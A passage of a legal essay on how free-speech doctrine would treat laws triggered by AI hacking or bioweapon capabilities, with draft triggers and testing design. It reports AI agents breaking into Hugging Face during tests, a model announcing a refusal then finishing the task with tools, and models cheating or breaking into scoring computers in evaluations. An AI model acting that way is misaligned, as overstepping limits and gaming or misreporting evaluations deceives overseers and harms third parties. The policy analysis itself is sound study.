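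New York's highest court sided with the owners because an order against the sexual activity alone could have solved the problem and left the books on sale. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986). Chief Justice Burger wrote that the sexual activity had no element of protected expression, so the First Amendment did not apply to the closure. He reasoned that almost any penalty has some effect on speech. For example, a thief in prison can't speak in the park, and someone who has paid damages has less money for political advertisements.

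Burger said the Court had reviewed such penalties under the First Amendment only when the penalized conduct was significantly expressive or the statute inevitably singled out people engaged in expression. A state would argue that its release ban meets neither condition. Hacking would correspond to the prostitution, and the model's answers to the books. If a court agreed, the state would need only a rational basis for the ban, no matter how many nurses and novelists lost access to the model.

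The comparison is imperfect because the deputy saw crimes, whereas a model that takes over a simulated network has harmed nobody. Banning the model resembles closing a bookshop because its back rooms could be used for prostitution. But Burger also wrote that the First Amendment would not help an owner who "knowingly allowed" fire code violations to persist, and a blocked fire exit is dangerous before there is any fire. An unused ability to break into networks is much more like the blocked exit. Burger was referring to "demonstrated" violations, so the state would want test results that the developer has seen, and a guess based on the size of the training run might not be enough.

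The booksellers could also sell the same books at another address. A developer can't offer a model's answers elsewhere without its hacking ability, because the same weights produce both. Its users could take their questions to a weaker model, and the state would compare that to buying the books from another shop. Burger used the possibility of relocation partly to explain why the closure was not a prior restraint, though he did not rest the decision on it. A developer that can't offer its model anywhere in the state has a stronger argument than the booksellers did that the ban is a prior restraint.

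The developer's best answer to *Arcara* is probably that the release ban penalizes a different kind of act. In Kenmore, sexual activity led to the closure. Under the release ban, nobody has hacked anything, and the state forbids the release itself. If a court thinks that offering the public a machine that answers questions is even partly expressive, then the penalized conduct has an expressive element, and *Arcara* no longer exempts the ban from review.

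Justice O'Connor, concurring, warned that a city could not use a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop whose books it disliked. An official with discretion to block AI releases because of their hacking ability could similarly use that power against a company for its opinions. In a lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), which supports Anthropic, says the label punished the company for refusing to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

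### The draft card and the ink tax

If *Arcara* doesn't apply, courts would likely turn to *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which a man publicly burned his draft card to protest the draft. The law against destroying draft cards did not target protest, and the Supreme Court upheld its use against him under what became the standard test for incidental burdens on speech. That test, an early form of intermediate scrutiny, required the restriction on speech to be no greater than is essential to the government's interest.

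A release ban triggered by hacking ability should meet most of this test, since protecting networks is important and a break-in causes harm without conveying anything. The parties would dispute whether the ban restricts more speech than necessary. New York's highest court had used this part of the test to strike down the bookshop's closure. A developer would likewise argue that the state could keep the model away from network tools, or require the company to check who its users are, and leave everyone else's access alone.

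The word "essential" is less strict than it sounds, because the Court now asks only whether a law burdens substantially more speech than necessary. A state can still fail that test, as Massachusetts did in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), where it had not considered milder measures that had worked elsewhere. The dispute over Fable 5 ended with a filter that reportedly blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, so a state that banned release would have to explain why a filter wasn't enough. It could reasonably answer that if a filter stopped 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

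*Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) is a more dangerous precedent for the state. Minnesota taxed large purchases of paper and ink. The tax fell almost entirely on newspapers, much as the ink ban that Kennedy imagined in *Sorrell* would fall on publishers. The Court therefore demanded a stronger justification and struck the tax down. It also said that newspapers must obey general economic rules such as antitrust and labour law.

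A hacking rule that covered all software would be general in that sense, but one that covered only large language models would apply almost exclusively to systems that talk to people. A high threshold of computing power would make the rule more like Minnesota's tax, which applied only to large purchases, because it would limit the burden to a few large companies. The state could answer that these models have a special characteristic that justifies treating them differently. That answer is strong if tests show that the models can break into networks and other software can't, but weak if the statute leaves out a specialised hacking program that has the same ability and no chat window.

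### The TikTok ban

In 2023, American TikTok users uploaded more than 5.5 billion videos. The following year, Congress barred companies from distributing or maintaining the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. TikTok said a sale was not feasible in the time allowed, and the government did not contest this, so the law amounted to a ban. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

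The Court never decided whether the First Amendment applied. It said it had no "clear framework" for rules on non-expressive activity that fall disproportionately on speakers, and assumed for the sake of argument that this was such a rule. Justice Sotomayor thought precedent left no doubt that the First Amendment applied. A state that relied only on *Arcara* would therefore take a considerable risk.

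The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting users' data, a reason that didn't depend on what the videos said. TikTok also could not have escaped the ban by changing its videos. A developer facing a hacking trigger is in much the same position, since training its model to avoid politics or chemistry wouldn't help. The comparison fails if the developer can pass the state's test only by making the model refuse to explain software flaws, because the law would then be pushing the developer to change what the model tells people.

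*TikTok* also helps the state defend restrictions based on capabilities that nobody has used. The companies argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, but the Court replied that it did not matter whether China had done so yet, because Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. The July intrusion into Hugging Face and results from cyber ranges would give a legislature a reasonable basis to predict that capable models will break into real systems.

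In the TikTok ruling, as in *Humanitarian Law Project*, the justices deferred to the federal government on national security, which would help a state less. They called their holding inherently narrow. They also stressed that the ban was conditional, since TikTok could continue under a different owner. An AI ban that ended when the developer removed or locked away the dangerous ability would fit that reasoning better than a permanent one. Justice Gorsuch, who doubted that the law was content-neutral, was reassured that officials had spent years negotiating with TikTok over alternatives.

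Congress also passed the law because China might secretly alter what Americans saw on the app. TikTok argued that this reason was about content and tainted the whole statute. The Court did not settle how to review a law with mixed reasons, because it found that Congress would have acted over the data alone. The House report was overwhelmingly about data. A legislature that bans a model for its hacking ability and also worries about its answers on nerve agents could use the same defence, but only if its records show that it would have banned the model for hacking alone.

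### Is a language model a bookshop or a press?

*Arcara* favors the state because the books and the prostitution merely shared a building. Speech and conduct are more closely linked in a language model, since the training that lets it explain how networks work also helps it attack them. FIRE et al. call Anthropic's Claude "fundamentally expressive" and say that the company's choices about its safeguards are expressive too. On that view, banning a model because of its harmful uses would also restrict expression, just as confiscating a printing press would, even if the state objected only to a use that had nothing to do with printing.

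Lawfare's article on SB 1047 takes the opposing view, that a general AI system is a tool people use for expression and for much else, such as designing proteins. The article would allow a state to make a developer shelve a model until safety methods improved, which it compares to the burn ban. It would object only to extreme abuses, such as regulators rejecting safety certifications unread or setting standards they know nobody can meet.

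Comparing a release ban to a burn ban makes the state's case look stronger than it is. A burn ban ends when it rains, and in the meantime protesters can still march and carry signs. A release ban might last until researchers learn to remove a dangerous ability from a model, which could take years. The comparison to a printing press is also flawed, because a press can't break into a water company unsupervised.

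A court can accept that the law applies because of something inexpressive, as in Kenmore, and still recognise that users lose a means of learning and writing, as TikTok's users did. Together, these findings suggest intermediate scrutiny. A judge might apply a stricter or more lenient standard, and could do so because the Court declined to give a framework in *TikTok*.

### Which duties cost the least speech?

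A state can respond to a model's hacking ability without banning the model. The duties below all use the same trigger but affect very different amounts of speech. The last column is a prediction based on the older cases.

| Duty on the developer | Speech affected | Likely review |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model privately | None | Rational basis |
| Protect the weights from theft and isolate test agents | Almost none | Rational basis |
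| Keep the model from operating tools that can reach other people's computers | Some agents that gather data or post messages for users | Rational basis or intermediate scrutiny |
| Publish test results and safety plans | The developer must speak | Depends on what it must publish |
| Withhold the model from the public | Every lawful answer the model would have given | Intermediate scrutiny or stricter |

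Testing and security duties cost money, as fire door requirements do, but requiring a developer to secure its weights doesn't keep any user from getting an answer. A court could uphold these duties under *Arcara* without deciding whether a language model speaks.

Limits on tools are easier to defend than limits on release because they target the danger more closely. A model can't open a valve unless a scaffold runs its commands. If the state requires the developer to have a person approve each connection between a capable model and the open internet, the nurse and the novelist can still get their answers. In the bookshop case, the equivalent would be clearing out the back room and leaving the shelves open, which is roughly what New York's highest court wanted. A challenger would struggle to name a less restrictive rule that worked as well.

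The rule would still affect some speech. Journalists use automated tools to collect public data, and a campaign might have its agent post leaflets online. A ban on all tools would stop both, along with calculators and calendars. A rule limited to tools that can attack other computers would restrict less speech, though some ordinary browsing tools can also do this when used skillfully. A court might then apply intermediate scrutiny, and the state would have to show that it had spared harmless uses as far as it reasonably could.

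Tool limits also have gaps. They work while the developer runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can write a new scaffold without them in an afternoon. So a state worried about open release may have to restrict the weights, whose status as speech is unsettled. And tool limits don't stop a model from writing an exploit for a human criminal to run.

These gaps give a state some reason to ban a model's release, and under intermediate scrutiny it may do so if milder rules would be less effective. But the July intrusion supports a ban less than it seems to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests, so keeping a model from the public would not have prevented it. Better isolation of the test agents might have prevented it without depriving the public of any speech.

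### When the duty is to publish

Reporting duties don't restrict the model or its users, but they can face stricter review than a security rule that costs far more, because they compel the developer to speak. Basing the trigger on a functional capability doesn't remove that problem. If a state requires every company whose model can break into networks to publish a report, the companies can still object that they are being forced to speak, even though hacking ability determines which of them the rule covers.

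*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three standards for such laws. Strict scrutiny is the default, because a rule that tells someone what to say is usually content-based. For commercial speech, courts may use *Central Hudson*, the milder test that Vermont's law failed in *Sorrell*. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test.

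AB 2013, the California training-data law that xAI is challenging, has no capability trigger. It covers generative AI systems that Californians can use and requires developers to summarize their training data. The summaries must address twelve topics, including the data's sources, when developers collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI said the state was trying to influence what its models would say, but Judge Jesus Bernal found nothing in the statute to support that. The language about biased data that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill.

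After classifying the summaries as commercial speech, Bernal had to choose between the two milder tests. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, he was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He refused to block the law, writing that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

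He left open whether California would ultimately win, because xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning and later evidence might prove that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands too much. These doubts have some merit. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, considers an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, was trained on one of her drawings. A summary might tell her a dataset's source and when the company collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

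xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. In the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute explains that it asked the Ninth Circuit for a relaxed standard wherever a law promotes accurate information about commercial products. At the hearing on November 18, according to Atkins, the judges cited their court's recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision as of November 28.

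The climate ruling shows how such a law can partly fail. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that California may require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court temporarily blocked the duties to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Measuring a company's own emissions takes less judgment than predicting how climate change will affect its profits.

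Sokhansanj and Arnold draw a similar line between facts and judgments, though they acknowledge that it isn't formal doctrine. The Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about cell phones and federal radiation guidelines. But it applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation, and to the reports on risks to children that California's design code required. Courts have also struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

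A functional trigger helps a little here, because hacking tests produce facts that a developer can report without taking sides, such as "the model took over the test network in 11 of 11 attempts." Many researchers would dispute a judgment such as "the model poses a catastrophic risk." The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, though, go well beyond test scores. California can say that each company chooses its own risk thresholds and needn't adopt the state's opinion, but the company still has to discuss a contested subject in public.

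Safety reports also may not be commercial speech. Bernal's reasoning depended on customers who were choosing between models. A customer may well want to know that a product can attack other computers, but a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory has no customers. If the state requires a report on that model, the argument for commercial speech is weak and strict scrutiny becomes more likely. But the July intrusion is a good reason to want reports on models that companies are still testing.

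Sending the report to an agency instead of the public may not solve the problem. In *PhRMA v. O'Day*, drug manufacturers challenging an Oregon disclosure law ask whether a "government reporting requirement" gets intermediate scrutiny, and passes it, merely because it aims to correct a lack of information about particular products (SCOTUSblog, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, 2026). The Supreme Court has not agreed to hear the case, but on June 22 it asked for the federal government's views. It does this for about a dozen of the thousands of petitions filed each term (Morgan, *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, 2026).

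xAI has joined in. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) supports the manufacturers with the argument that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny. If the Court took the case and agreed, a state could still order a developer to test its model for hacking ability and secure it, but it would have a much harder time ordering the developer to tell anyone the results.

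## How could a trigger be written and tested so that it rests on action?

A legislature that wants its law to depend on an AI system's ability to act has to define that ability, and someone has to be able to test for it. Either the definition or the test can make the law depend on the system's answers instead.

### Three draft triggers

These drafts are illustrations and come from no actual bill:

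- Weapons draft: this Act applies to any model that can give a person without specialist training expert-level help in making a biological or chemical weapon.
- Intrusion draft: this Act applies to any AI system that can enter another party's computer without permission and run commands there while no person directs it.
- Score draft: this Act applies to any model that scores at least 60 out of 100 on the Combined Dangerous Capability Benchmark.

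A model's ability to teach triggers the weapons draft, so an official has to judge the meaning of the model's answers. A challenger would attack the draft as content-based, like SB 53's branch on weapons assistance. The challenger would probably also call "expert-level" vague, since experts disagree about how much help an answer gives.

The intrusion draft depends on whether the system ran a command on a computer it had no permission to use. An official may need to read the logs to find out, but *City of Austin* allows that kind of reading. The challenger would do better to attack the draft's loose wording. In a simulated network, the tester owns every computer, so the system never enters "another party's" machine. The statute should therefore say that a simulation counts. "While no person directs it" is also unclear if an operator types one suggestion in three hours. The state could define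 the phrase by requiring the system to succeed in the test without receiving any human message after the initial goal.

The people who built the benchmark may have judged meaning when they wrote the questions and marked the answers, although the score draft looks the most neutral because an official only has to compare two numbers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benchmark averages a virology quiz, a chemistry quiz and a set of intrusion tasks. The Act applies to a model that scores 90, 90 and 0, an average of 60, purely because of what it can explain. It does not apply to one that scores 30, 30 and 90, an average of 50, although that model is far better at breaking into computers. A challenger would call the score a proxy for subject matter, which the Court warned about in *Reed*, and would add that an average does not show which danger justifies the burden.

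SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, publishes a combined score called the "Bio Capabilities Index" on a dashboard that covers both question tests and practical tasks. Such an index is a sensible way to track progress over time, but it would make a poor legal trigger.

### Question tests and task tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, scores what a model tells people. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical laboratory work with viruses, such as growing them in cells or working out why an experiment failed. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help with a weapon.

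Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialisms, according to the test's developers, quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. SecureBio (2026) gave the test to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken it. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

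GPT-5.6 Sol improved more on World-Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about biology that only a handful of specialists know. It scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. Models answer in their own words, and a rubric lists what each answer must and must not contain. Because the rubric describes what a good answer tells its reader, a trigger based on this score would be about as content-based as a trigger can be.

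A fixed score on a question test also goes out of date. Epoch AI found that models had scored close to perfect on most public biology tests of this kind, though the VCT was an exception at the time. A statute that named one of the easier tests would soon apply to nearly every model on the market.

Task tests score what a system completes. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to write a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method. The agents had a command line, web search and a simulator of the robot. Software then checked whether the program ran, moved the right volumes of the right reagents, and incubated the mixture correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores in all ten of their runs. Nine human experts, who had up to five hours each, averaged 0.20 out of 1.

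Liu and colleagues recommend that kind of automatic checking over grading by people or other models, because its results are easier for others to reproduce. It would also help a state in court, since nobody would have to judge what a text means.

A capability isn't functional just because software can score it, though. In another ABC-Bench task, the agent designs DNA fragments that a laboratory could order from a supplier and assemble. A program can check the list, but the fragments exist only as a written list until somebody orders them. A legislature therefore has to look at how the harm would happen, which the format of the test doesn't show.

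Task tests catch behavior that a reader of the text would miss. On a protein design workflow, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes stated a refusal and then kept using its tools until it had finished part or all of the task, so an evaluator who read only the first line of the reply would have recorded a refusal.

### Same weights, different score

Suppose a statute applies the intrusion draft to any system that completes at least half of a fixed set of intrusion tasks. A company tests its model in January with a simple scaffold that runs one command at a time. In March a contractor connects the same model to a better scaffold, which keeps notes, retries failed commands and divides the work between several copies of the model.

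| Setup (identical weights) | Intrusion tasks completed | Does the statute apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window, no tools | 0% | No |
| Simple scaffold, January | 10% | No |
| Better scaffold, March | 60% | Yes |

The duty applies in March but not in January, although nobody retrained the model. The free speech position also differs between the rows. In the chat window, the model can only explain software flaws to a person, so a law that applied to it there would have to survive a free speech challenge as a rule about information. With the better scaffold, it carries out the break-in itself. The model and scaffold together have the functional capability, which is why the intrusion draft refers to a system and not to a model.

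Results also depend on the test setup. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to write programs for a real laboratory robot, and it did better there than in the simulator. They suspect this was because a person in the laboratory kept sending back error messages until the program ran, while in simulation the model didn't always check its own work. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a curve of scores at different levels of reasoning effort, or how much the model thinks about a problem, because a single score would be less complete.

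So the statute has to specify the scaffold. A fixed reference scaffold lets a company know in advance whether the law applies, but it will be obsolete within months. Requiring "the best scaffold available" would track the danger more closely, but no company could be sure it had found the best one. A reasonable compromise would be to test with the strongest scaffold the developer itself uses or sells, and to retest at regular intervals.

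The statute also has to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget. If each attempt at a task had an independent 10% chance of success, a system allowed ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time, so the January model might cross the threshold without a new scaffold. Real attempts aren't independent, and some tasks may be beyond the model however often it tries. The statute should also say whether the developer's safeguards are on or off during the test. SecureBio ran its tests with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, so its results show what the model can do but not what an ordinary customer would get.

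*Five Things* (2026) reports that METR did not consider any of its measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities robust, because the result depended on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. Deciding how to score such runs should be fairly easy for an intrusion trigger. If a system breaks into the scoring computer, the run should count as a success because the system has demonstrated the ability the statute covers, even though it failed the assignment.

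The hardest drafting question is who owes the duty in March. If the developer owes it, the company will say that the state is regulating it for a contractor's work and is really restricting the weights. If the contractor owes it, the duty may fall on a small firm that can't inspect the model. The problem is worse for models that anyone can download, such as Beam, which Reflection AI built for work by agents (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection AI can test Beam with its own scaffold but can't control the scaffolds other people write. I would put the duty on the developer for scaffolds it supplies and on whoever assembles the system for the rest, although small contractors would still owe a duty for models they can't inspect.

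A trigger that names a test but not its setup isn't specific, and Mark and Scher expect specificity to decide whether courts strike down AI approval schemes or leave them in place.

### When a recipe runs a machine

In February 2026 OpenAI described an experiment in which GPT-5 directed a laboratory in Boston belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein in a mixture of cell contents, without living cells. As Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, explain, the work went round in a loop:

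1. GPT-5 produced a file that specified the ingredients for dozens of mixtures on a plate of 384 tiny wells.
2. A program checked that the design was valid and that the machines could carry it out.
3. Ginkgo's software turned the file into instructions for robots, which mixed the ingredients, incubated the plate and measured the protein.
4. The measurements went back to GPT-5, which designed the next batch.

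After six rounds, the best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous best published method. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 on 580 plates. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested only one protein and that people still had to improve the procedures and handle reagents.

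Each file was a recipe, and the robots in Boston mixed the ingredients whether or not anyone had understood it, so the capability was functional. If GPT-5 had written the recipe in a chat window instead, a technician could have read it, doubted it or thrown it away.

GPT-5 also wrote laboratory notebook entries in ordinary English. In early entries, it noted that repeated measurements of the same mixture varied too much, and the staff changed how they prepared some ingredients. In later entries, it suggested new ingredients, and the staff bought those they could find. These suggestions had an effect only because people read them and found them convincing. So the same model produced both kinds of output in one experiment, and a law could regulate the files without regulating the notebook.

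I think such a law could name a dangerous substance without becoming content-based if it applied only when a system makes equipment produce the substance and no person decides on the steps. It would then concern a physical product, as drug manufacturing laws do, and wouldn't cover a chatbot that explained the same chemistry to a reader. Evaluators could test the ability safely by asking the system for a harmless product and checking whether the machines made it. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they sequenced the DNA that the robot had assembled from o4-mini's programs and found that it was correct in all three experiments.

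A challenger would reply that people were involved in all of this, and they were, though in very different roles. Ginkgo's staff mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies. Liu's assistant told the model where things were, ran its programs as written and copied error messages back to it. Neither job required anyone to judge whether the recipe was a good idea.

Other laboratories give people more say. AutoLabs, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a scientist's goals into robot instructions that a person reviews before the machine starts, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*. Its robot fully carried out two of five test experiments. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon planned chemistry for a robotic laboratory built with the company Molecule.one. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*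 that chemists adjusted the first plan of 384 experiments before the robots ran it. Almost all the experiments failed to give the intended result because two starting materials reacted badly together, a problem neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed.

If a chemist actually reviews the plan, any harm depends on the decision of someone who understood it, so the capability becomes more informational. A trigger limited to unreviewed runs would not cover that case. This seems acceptable when the reviewer is competent and has time to refuse, although the missed reaction shows that competent reviewers overlook things. It isn't acceptable if a company can escape the law by paying someone to approve runs without examining them, so the statute needs a standard for review, preferably one more exact than SB 53's "meaningful" oversight.

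### Keeping weapons advice in a separate branch

A law confined to action would not cover weapons advice. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. If it had no laboratory and couldn't break into anything, its developer would have no duties under the intrusion draft, even if a customer used its answers to grow a pathogen. That kind of use is the main danger for anyone who worries mostly about engineered pandemics. How much the omission would reduce safety depends on uplift, meaning how much a model's answers add to what a person could do without them, and the evidence on that is mixed.

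A legislature can cover weapons advice and reduce the risk that a court will strike down the whole trigger by putting each kind of capability in its own branch and adding a severability clause. The clause provides that if a court strikes down one provision, the others remain in force. Courts generally ask whether the remaining text can work without the lost part and whether the legislature would have wanted it to. The clause is good evidence of what the legislature wanted, but it can't fix text that no longer makes sense.

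In the free speech case *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court severed an exception from Congress's ban on automated calls to mobile phones and left the ban standing. The Court removed the exception, which allowed calls collecting government-backed debts, because it favoured one subject over others.

Probably the strongest reason not to use a combined score is that a court couldn't strike part of it and leave the rest working. If the weapons draft and the intrusion draft were separate branches, a court could strike the first and leave the second in force. But if it removed the virology and chemistry questions from the score draft, a score of 60 would no longer have a clear meaning, and a judge who picked a new threshold would be writing the law.

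Separate branches also let a legislature match the duty to the legal risk. It could require isolation and limits on tools for systems that can break into computers, and ask only for private testing where the worry is what a model tells people. Its findings should give separate reasons for each branch, so that a fear of what chatbots teach isn't taken as the reason for the intrusion branch.

The drawback is complexity. Each branch needs its own test and its own setup, and someone has to keep them current.

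### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid most of this by regulating large AI developers as companies, much as the law regulates banks. Their sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, so no one would have to test a model to know whether the law applies.

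They object to triggers based on a model's characteristics partly because a system's abilities also come from its scaffold, the software around the model, and from the computing power that runs it. Training compute, the usual stand-in for capability, has the same weakness. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold.

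If finding a dangerous ability creates the duty, as in all three drafts above, a company also has a reason not to look for it. A legislature that wants to use such a trigger must first require testing from a group of companies chosen on grounds other than whether their models have the ability.

A spending threshold also has an advantage in a First Amendment case, because a sum of money has no subject matter. But the definition of covered research refers to training on "extensive, diverse datasets of natural language or other modalities" to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. A challenger would argue that this singles out a few companies whose products talk to people, and would cite the Minnesota ink tax. The state could answer that banks also face special rules once they are large enough to be dangerous.

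The threshold determines only who is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the duties open, and mention possibilities from public disclosure to the kind of oversight nuclear plants face. If a regulator used the law to make a billion-dollar company suppress its model's answers about toxins, the company would have the same free speech claim as under the weapons draft.

The more serious objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan raise themselves, is that a law about the largest companies will miss many of the systems that matter if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leading ones. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those systems. This may happen soon for cyber tasks, where the best downloadable models are only months behind the closed ones. A small company that adapts such a model for hacking could spend a tiny fraction of $1 billion.

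The two approaches work better together. A spending threshold can decide which companies must test their systems regularly, so that none of them benefits from skipping tests. The intrusion branch can then apply to any system known to be capable of intrusion, whatever its maker spent. The weapons branch, which is more likely to lose in court, can be kept separate and impose lighter duties. The small company would still have no duty to test, so a regulator might learn of its system's abilities only after someone had used them.
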